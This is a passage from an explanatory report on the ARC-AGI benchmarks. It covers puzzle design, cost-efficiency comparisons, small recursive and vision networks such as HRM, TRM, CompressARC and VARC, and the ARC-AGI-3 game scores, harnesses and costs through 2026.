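*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a typical puzzle. Light-blue lines divide a black grid into nine boxes. In the output, the top box is red, the bottom blue, the left yellow, the right green and the middle magenta, while the corners stay black. The lines fall in different places in each input-output pair, so copying an earlier answer does not work.

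Chollet tried to hold prior knowledge constant by designing puzzles that require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. One study put the average for ordinary people at about 60%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. Two to ten untrained people tried each of its puzzles, and at least two solved each one.

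### Why cost appears beside accuracy

A program can solve some of these puzzles by brute force. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of handwritten operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Liao and Gu list a score of 40% for a later program of this kind. Neither program learned anything, so accuracy alone does not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

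Large models raised the same problem at far greater expense. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Data Phoenix reported critics' complaints that the benchmark set no limit on computation. It estimated that o3's lighter setting cost about $200 per puzzle, based on the price of another OpenAI model. The heavier setting, which achieved the record score, used about 172 times as many resources, which implies roughly $34,000 per puzzle.

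The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the contests, now plots accuracy against cost per puzzle because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, intelligence involves solving problems with minimal resources. The leaderboard leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. The limit is much stricter in the foundation's contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where entrants get $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

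*ARC-AGI-3* says that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. At $20 an hour, that comes to 17 cents and $1.67.

### From o3 to the 2026 contest

The price of a good score on ARC-AGI-1 fell quickly. By August 2025, according to The Decoder, Grok 4 scored about 68% at $1 per puzzle and GPT-5 scored 65.7% at 51 cents. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 54.3% at 12 cents, already less than a person's time would cost.

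ARC-AGI-2 was almost untouched at its release. GPT-4.5 scored 0%, and Data Phoenix gave an estimate of 4% for o3's lighter setting. Within two years the best systems passed 85%:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
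| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | at most $0.42 |
| | A person, at $20 an hour | | $1.67 |

The company Poetiq built a harness, the software around a model, that makes the model check and revise its answers. It added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and multiplied the cost by 38. GPT-5.5 later scored far higher for about what it costs to pay a person to solve the puzzles.

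The last system comes from the contest whose results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Its cost in the table assumes that the $50 budget still applied. Contest entries and company models are scored on different hidden sets, because the contest puzzles never leave ARC Prize's control, whereas testing a company's model means sending puzzles to its servers.

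In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. If efficiency means the cost of running a system, that gap closed within the year. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting models during the test, both of which earlier entrants had used in some form.

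Running cost covers only part of Chollet's definition, which also includes the experience a system had before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for these puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains on the successful reasoning, possibly for millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes that leading models have had heavy exposure to such material, whether or not their developers intended it. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although its prompt didn't explain the color code.

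### Test-time training

Test-time training works with much smaller models and adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the puzzle it has to solve. In 2024 the method raised the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5%.

A puzzle has only about three examples, so the training program makes altered copies, for instance by rotating every grid in the puzzle or swapping red and blue throughout. Each copy has a consistent rule closely related to the original rule. After training briefly on these copies, the model predicts the answer for many versions of the test grid. The program then reverses the alterations in these predictions and submits the two most common answers.

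NVARC, the 2025 winner, used this method with a pretrained model of 4 billion parameters and many artificial puzzles. The networks that caused more excitement that year had no pretraining on language or photographs, and they learned about each puzzle mostly by training on its own examples.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, or HRM. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. HRM has 27 million parameters, and its design draws on the idea that some regions of the brain work slowly and abstractly while others handle fast detail. It consists of two small transformers, a slow module and a fast one:

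1. The program turns the input grid into a sequence of tokens and adds a learned code that identifies the puzzle and the alteration applied to it.
2. The fast module updates its internal state twice, using the input and the slow module's current state.
3. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result. The network goes through this cycle of fast and slow updates twice, which makes one pass.
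4. The slow module's state then yields a complete answer grid and a score for whether to stop.
5. If the network continues, the next pass starts from the states that the last one reached. There can be up to 16 passes, and training corrects the network after each of them.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on about 960 puzzles, with up to 1,000 altered copies of each. The training data included the examples, but not the answers, from the 400 public puzzles they would test it on. HRM scored 40.3% on those puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Claude 3.7 on the official leaderboard. Posts about HRM on X drew more than 4 million views.

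ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.68. The leaderboard scores for o3-mini and Claude also come from hidden puzzles, so 32% is the fairer figure to compare with them. Given that the test had only 100 puzzles, HRM was about level with o3-mini. That was still remarkable for a network of its size with no pretraining on text, and ARC Prize found no sign that it had merely overfitted the public set.

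### What the brain-inspired design contributed

ARC Prize also ran ablation experiments on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where its own copy of HRM scored 41%. These experiments remove or change one part of a system at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | about 5 points lower |
| Training with two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
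| Training with eight passes instead of one | about twice the score |
| Training only on the 400 puzzles in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies per puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost no change |
| 30 altered copies instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy, which had attracted most of the attention, therefore contributed little. The 5-point gap may overstate its effect, since ARC Prize did not tune the replacement transformer and HRM used more computation. Repeated refinement mattered far more, mainly during training. When tested with only one pass, a network trained with 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

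ARC Prize concluded that HRM learns little that carries over from one puzzle to another, but its results support only a weaker claim. HRM's score fell by a quarter when it was trained without the other 560 puzzles, and it could still apply what it learned from some of the remaining 400 to others. ARC Prize guessed that a network trained on each puzzle separately would score about 21%. If so, almost half of HRM's score came from learning across puzzles.

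The identifying code is a more serious limitation. HRM receives one input grid and the code, without the puzzle's other examples, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was absent from training, so every new puzzle requires more training. A language model can read the examples in its prompt and answer without further training. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the network the examples directly had worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but that codes did much better on a set as small as ARC.

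### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified HRM and got better results. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaces the two modules with one network of two layers and 7 million parameters. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps track of the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes:

1. The network updates its notes six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes.
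2. It updates the answer once, using the notes.
3. It repeats these two steps twice more. Only the last repetition counts when training works out how to adjust the weights.
4. Training compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the network, which then starts another round from its current answer and notes. There are up to 16 rounds.

Each round sends the puzzle through the equivalent of 42 layers, so the full process is as deep as a network of 672 layers.

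Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the parts of TRM's design on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples. HRM solved 55.0% and TRM solved 87.4%. With two separate networks, as in HRM, TRM solved 82.4%, and with four layers instead of two it solved 79.5%. The largest drop, to 56.5%, came from restoring HRM's shortcut of computing corrections from only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues had defended that shortcut partly on the grounds that a brain could plausibly do something similar. At least on Sudoku, most of the improvement came from removing one of HRM's more brain-like features.

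TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. TRM depends on the same kind of identifying code, and the released network gets every puzzle wrong if the code is blank or random. Voting over altered copies of each puzzle raises TRM's score by about 11 points compared with making a single guess.

Although the network is tiny, training it for ARC took about three days on four H100 chips, or up to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the rate assumed earlier. That is up to 10¹⁸ FLOP for each of the 400 test puzzles, about 30 times what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use in 30 seconds. According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), answering also takes a lot of computation for the network's size, because reusing the same layers saves parameters but not computation.

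### CompressARC

Liao and Gu, at Carnegie Mellon University, went further with CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples and test grid.

The method relies on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest full description of some data is most likely to have captured its rule. Describing the puzzle with the colored boxes by the positions of the lines and which color goes with which direction takes far fewer words than describing it cell by cell. A wrong answer would break the pattern and make the description longer.

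Searching through all short programs would take impossibly long, so CompressARC uses a neural network to approximate the search:

1. The program draws random numbers from an adjustable distribution and feeds them into the network.
2. The network outputs probabilities for the color of every cell in the whole puzzle, including the missing answer.
3. The program estimates how long a description of the puzzle would be:

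   length ≈ information in the network's input + information needed to correct its errors on the known grids

4. Backpropagation adjusts the distribution and the weights to reduce this length, and the program repeats the process 2,000 times. Nothing fixes the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever fits the shortest description it has found.

On the puzzle with the boxes, the network reproduced the light-blue lines after about 50 steps. By step 200 it was filling the spaces between them with patches of color, and by step 350 the outer boxes had the right colors. Liao and Gu then examined the learned input and found nearly all its information in four parts, which recorded where the lines were and which color went with each direction.

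CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while a standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored 4%. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a chip for gaming computers with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. That is at most 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per puzzle, close to the estimate for 30 seconds of a brain's activity.

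This is the most data-efficient result on ARC, but much of the knowledge came from the designers. They built the network to treat rotated, reflected and color-swapped versions of a puzzle alike, and gave it special operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to decide what to build in. Chollet's definition counts all of this as priors. CompressARC also fails on puzzles that need an operation it lacks. For example, it can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one.

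### ARC as a vision problem

HRM and TRM process each grid as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes text. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each grid as a picture. Its system, VARC, is a standard vision transformer with 18 million parameters. It places each grid at a random position and size on a larger canvas and learns to turn the input picture into the output picture.

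VARC first trains on the 400 public training puzzles, plus 1,000 extra program-generated examples of each. Test-time training then takes about 70 seconds for each new puzzle. A single model scored 54.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and an ensemble scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person. In *RoSeViT*, Liu and Shang (2026) later raised the ensemble's score to 62.6% by separating the part of the network that infers the rule from the part that draws the answer.

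VARC's gain over TRM came partly from better priors. Features suited to images, such as two-dimensional positions and random resizing, together added 27.7 points. VARC also trained on more varied data than HRM and TRM, which used only altered copies of existing puzzles. Without the first stage of training, VARC scored 26.4%, which fits the estimate that about half of HRM's score came from learning across puzzles.

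Hu and colleagues got scores about 10 points higher when they did test-time training for each puzzle separately instead of for all of them together. VARC produces each prediction in a single pass, without refining it, so repeated refinement, the most useful part of HRM, is not essential either.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent developer Mithil Vakde, describes a small transformer that learns to predict the next token of each puzzle. It has an identifying code for each puzzle and trains from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples of the test puzzles. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming chip. By comparison, ARC Prize's run of HRM on 100 hidden puzzles cost $148.50.

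| Network | Parameters | Puzzles used in training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | only the one it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 27 million | about 960 | 40% | 5% |
| Vakde's transformer | small | training and test puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 7 million | about 960 | 45% | 8% |
| VARC, one model | 18 million | 400, then the one it is solving | 54.5% | 8.3% |
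| VARC, ensemble | 73 million | 400, then the one it is solving | 60.4% | 11.1% |

These results come from the systems' own developers and are mostly on public puzzles. HRM scored lower on hidden puzzles, which suggests that some of the other systems would too. The number of training puzzles is for ARC-AGI-1.

The networks all train on the examples of the puzzles they have to solve, and use either altered copies of those examples or a built-in equivalent. This combination works well on ARC-AGI-1 with several quite different designs, including an ordinary transformer. It works much less well on ARC-AGI-2, where rules often combine several steps and no network in the table scores above 11%.

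### Beyond the puzzles

HRM and TRM can also learn to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes from 1,000 training examples of each. HRM found the shortest path in 74.5% of 30-by-30 mazes, and TRM in 85.3%. In the same comparison, DeepSeek's R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none of the Sudoku puzzles or mazes. Conventional programs solve both kinds of problem exactly, so the achievement is learning to solve them from few examples.

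Each task needs a separately trained network, and sometimes a different design. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. None of these networks can hold a conversation, write code or take instructions. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that TRM gives only one answer to each question, which rules out tasks such as writing, where many answers are acceptable. ARC Prize expects that HRM's approach will not generalize, because HRM stores the rule it learns implicitly in its weights rather than as a program it could reuse.

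Wang and colleagues see much more potential, and call HRM a step toward general-purpose reasoning systems. They argue that a standard transformer has too few layers for problems that require many steps in sequence, and that writing out a chain of reasoning in words is a slow "crutch" that takes a lot of data. They think a network that reasons internally could avoid both problems. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, they found that activity in the slow module contained about three times as many independent patterns as activity in the fast one, by a standard measure. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25, and an untrained HRM showed no such difference. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and ARC Prize's ablation gives little reason to think that the separation explains HRM's scores on ARC.

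Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that reusing a small network helps because it reduces overfitting when data are scarce, but she says she has no theory to support this. She also says researchers still need to work out how such networks scale. Liao and Gu present CompressARC as a proof of concept for a route to general AI that could complement pretraining. They suggest trying compression in fields where data are scarce, such as drug discovery.

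Other researchers have also studied networks of this kind, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen papers on them. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats HRM as a single module that runs repeatedly and raises its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 96.9%. The clearest practical use of these networks on ARC so far has been in NVARC's winning entry, which, according to ARC Prize (2025), combined parts based on TRM with a much larger pretrained model.

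## Actions needed to learn an unfamiliar game (ARC-AGI-3)

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver all the examples at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts the player into a small video game without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out how it works. The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves the player needs compared with people. The best models scored under 1% at launch. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful person on almost every level.

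### A game without instructions

One of the 25 public games is code-named ls20. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes it as a game in which the player moves around a map and brings a symbol to another object. The symbol has to match, and the player must transform it several times on the way.

A person playing an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and a model receives the same picture as a grid of symbols. Both also get a list of the available moves, which can include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that players get no list of objects, no statement of the rules or the goal, and no reward for partial progress. They have to work out which shape they control,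 what the other shapes do and what completes a level.

The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. A program that moves at random wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. Later levels combine several rules. ARC Prize aimed for games in which random play would win a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

The concern about random play came from a preview contest in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned during play which moves changed the picture, then tried those more often. It completed 18 levels with 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 per completed level. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned where to click.

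The finished benchmark has 135 games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 hidden games and contest entries on another 55, which are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, geometry and simple physics, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, they considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

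### How the scoring works

ARC Prize calls its measure relative human action efficiency. The score for a completed level is

level score = (human baseline ÷ moves the AI used)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without squaring, it would score 10%. A model that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 14 scores 51%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize systems that succeed by trying everything.

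In an official test, the model in this example would score zero, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, here 50. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or use its developer's internal tools, without lowering its score.

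Later levels count for more. A game's first level has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. The game ls20 has seven levels, so the weights add up to 28. A model that completed the first four at the human pace and then got stuck would score 10/28, or 36%. A level can earn up to 115%, so doing one level quickly can make up for doing another slowly, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

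A model could therefore score 50% by completing every level with about 40% more moves than the human baseline, or by completing half the games in the baseline number of moves and no levels in the rest.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize set the baseline by testing members of the public at a center in San Francisco. It reports 486 participants in the technical report and 458 in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. Nobody mentioned AI to them. They had one attempt at each game but could restart a level.

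About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize therefore calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans, meaning that people as a group can complete every game. The typical person does much worse, and in the published data for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players completed one game, r11l, while only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

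The first version of the scoring used the second-best human player's move count as the baseline for each level and capped each level's score at 100%. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that human and AI scores were not on the same scale, because the 100% for people meant that somebody had solved every game, whereas a model had to match a near-best player on every level to score 100%. Critics online doubted that a test on which an average person might score below 50% could measure general intelligence. Chollet replied that the scoring was meant to discount brute force and reward progress on harder levels.

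ARC Prize soon changed two of the rules. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level. The old baseline partly rewarded luck, because on at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player could know it. ARC Prize also raised the cap to 115%, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still could not score 100%. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

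The new baseline is still demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% is well ahead of the average person.

In another respect, though, the baseline favors machines. Participants earned bonuses for completing games within a limited time, not for using fewer moves, and trying a move to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. A model that reasons for a long time before each move can therefore beat the baseline partly by replacing moves with computation.

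### From under 1% to 100%

| Date (2026) | System | Standard harness | Provider's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no figure |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | no figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no figure |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
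| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | no figure | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores come from the hidden games used to test companies' models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the high scores for Fable 5.2 and Carbon without naming a harness in the same row, but they probably come from the providers' harnesses, as the scores beside them for Argon and GPT-6.2 do.

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. The early models failed despite noticing useful details. They could correctly see what a move did to one part of the screen and still form a false idea of how the game worked.

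Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make substantial progress on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had completed before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and came up with its own equations for reflections. Astra doubled Opus 5's score about two months later.

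Smaller models have mostly scored near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3, even when they do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The games evidently require more than inferring a rule from examples, because the player also has to remember what happened and decide what to try.

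Entries in the annual Kaggle contest can score well even though ARC Prize strictly limits their computation. Winners must publish their code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won in 2026 with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs no longer relied on near-random search. Its entry The Duck, which led the contest in June, ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck writes and runs Python code to examine the board and choose moves, and it deletes the oldest messages when its context fills up. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that handmade tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from letting it see images and from better base models. The teams in second and third place that month both used Gemma-4-31B, another pretrained model, to choose moves from pictures of the board without writing code.

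Tufa Labs' final score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, but the two are not directly comparable because contest entries play different hidden games and entrants can design their software specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The result is still impressive for software that has to run offline on a limited budget.

### Why the harness mattered so much

A harness determines what information a model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's visible reply but discards its private reasoning after each move, so the model has to work out the game again from its notes and a record of earlier moves. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at 42 pictures at most, though some games take hundreds of moves.

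OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized the conversation when it became too long. Together, these changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth of what it had been. With its earlier reasoning available, the model spent less time on each move and followed plans more consistently.

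According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize initially defended its own setup, saying that a fair comparison required a standard approach without provider-specific settings. It now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the provider's. In its tests of Astra, the provider's harness raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. On the games that Astra completed with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's.

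Whether a harness counts as outside help depends on what it contains. ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of custom harnesses. In an early test, one built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model stayed at 0% on bp35 because a strategy that people had devised for some games did not work on another. Chollet argued that a general intelligence should not need this kind of help, because ordinary people don't.

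OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. They give the model a working memory, which every human player already has, so the provider's harness is the fairer test for comparing models with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and no model has yet scored above 81.2% that way.

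Other harnesses had achieved high scores on the public games before Astra came out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several from July with scores of 99% or 100%, all reported by their developers. Many work in a similar way:

1. The model writes a program that simulates the game according to its current theory of the rules.
2. The harness runs the program on the moves made so far and compares its predictions with what really happened.
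3. If they disagree, the model revises the program.
4. Once the predictions fit, the model searches for a winning plan inside the simulation and then tries it in the game.

Zeng and Wang's team used this approach in a harness called Schema, which scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, and because the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Still, the models' weights were unchanged, so models that scored in single digits in the official tests could already learn many of the games when they had a good way to record and check their theories.

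In April, ARC Prize predicted that the best general ideas from such harnesses would eventually become part of the models. Its example was chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of how OpenAI trained its models.

### How Astra learned the games

Astra's notes suggest that it had learned to do much of this by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules, using a shorthand it made up as it went along. Earlier models did something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and held more information in less space.

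In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate colored mechanisms. Astra wrote down a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two mechanisms. It recorded the controls in the same style. The entry "rotate=(49,18)" means that clicking the cell at (49,18) rotates a mechanism. In another game, wa30, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

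Notes like these probably save moves because a correct rule also covers situations that the model has not tried yet. Once the notes correctly describe what each control does, Astra can work through a plan in them and discard a bad one without making a move. In the standard harness, the notes also serve as its memory. The provider's harness preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so it is less clear how much the shorthand contributed to the 99.9% score.

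When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. For the more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so these runs are not a fair comparison with people.

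Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. These results come from runs in OpenAI's own harness, with Astra at its highest reasoning setting.

ARC Prize noticed that leading models now tend to make little progress on a game until they grasp its rules, and then usually play about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain why scores rose so quickly, since a model that becomes slightly better at finding the rules can go from a score near zero to nearly full marks on a game.

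### What a run costs

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for all 55 hidden games, to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
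| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In OpenAI's harness, more effort also made a run cheaper, probably because better planning reduces the number of moves, and every move requires another call to the model.

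The cheapest run cost $315 a game and the most expensive cost $905. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. The cheapest run cost about 25 times as much per game as a person.

That comparison leaves out people's failed attempts. If people complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra then costs about nine times as much as a person per completed game. The hidden games are harder, so people probably complete fewer of them, which would narrow the gap further.

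Some of the community harnesses are much cheaper. A coding agent called baseline1 scored 99% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game, according to its developer. That is less than a person costs per completed game, although only on the easier games.

ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a brain uses. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a brain uses 0.6 cents of energy in a 90-minute session, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's cheapest run costs about 470,000 times as much per game. ARC Prize considers energy a closer comparison than pay, because most of a participant's fee is for time and willingness to take part. But the price of running Astra also covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit OpenAI makes. If electricity made up a tenth of that price, Astra would use about 47,000 times as much energy per game as a person's brain. This energy gap, like the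 one between data centers and childhoods, depends heavily on hardware. None of these figures include the cost of training Astra.

### Human efficiency from a conventional model

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people. It thought that even a system that could complete the games might need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods such as StochasticGoose still need far more, but Astra, a large pretrained model of the usual kind, reached human-level action efficiency within six months of the launch.

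ARC-AGI-3 is now much less useful for detecting a rival paradigm, because conventional models already get high scores. A high score would be stronger evidence from a system with little pretraining, which would have to learn the games without Astra's enormous amount of earlier experience. StochasticGoose learned as it played, but needed thousands of moves for each level. The contest entries that replaced it do far better because they start from pretrained language models.

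Astra's result also measures only learning after training, so it is weak evidence of how efficiently the model learned during training. Some of that training may have been on similar games. ARC Prize warned in its technical report that developers could generate lookalike games for practice, as they could with the earlier puzzles. Memorizing the 25 public games would not help much because the hidden ones mostly use different rules, but practice at working out the rules of a wide range of invented games could help a great deal. It would also make the hidden games less unfamiliar to the model than they were to the human testers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, and rapid gains by three companies could equally come from general improvements in reasoning and memory.

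Whether Astra had special preparation matters for another claim in the same report. ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can check their answers exactly, whereas people's reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a particular field. ARC-AGI-3 gives players very little information except that they have completed a level, and its designers tried to exclude specialized knowledge. If Astra had no special preparation, its success is strong evidence that conventional models can reason well outside the fields they were trained on, but if it practiced on thousands of similar games, ARC Prize's argument remains plausible.

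ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step toward more general ability, but does not consider the model a general intelligence. It reserves that term for a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system had met that standard. The games are small and turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. Much of what people learn to do has none of these features. A new employee, for instance, must deal with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully defined.

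The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require players to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

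## Whether gains at small scale survive at large scale

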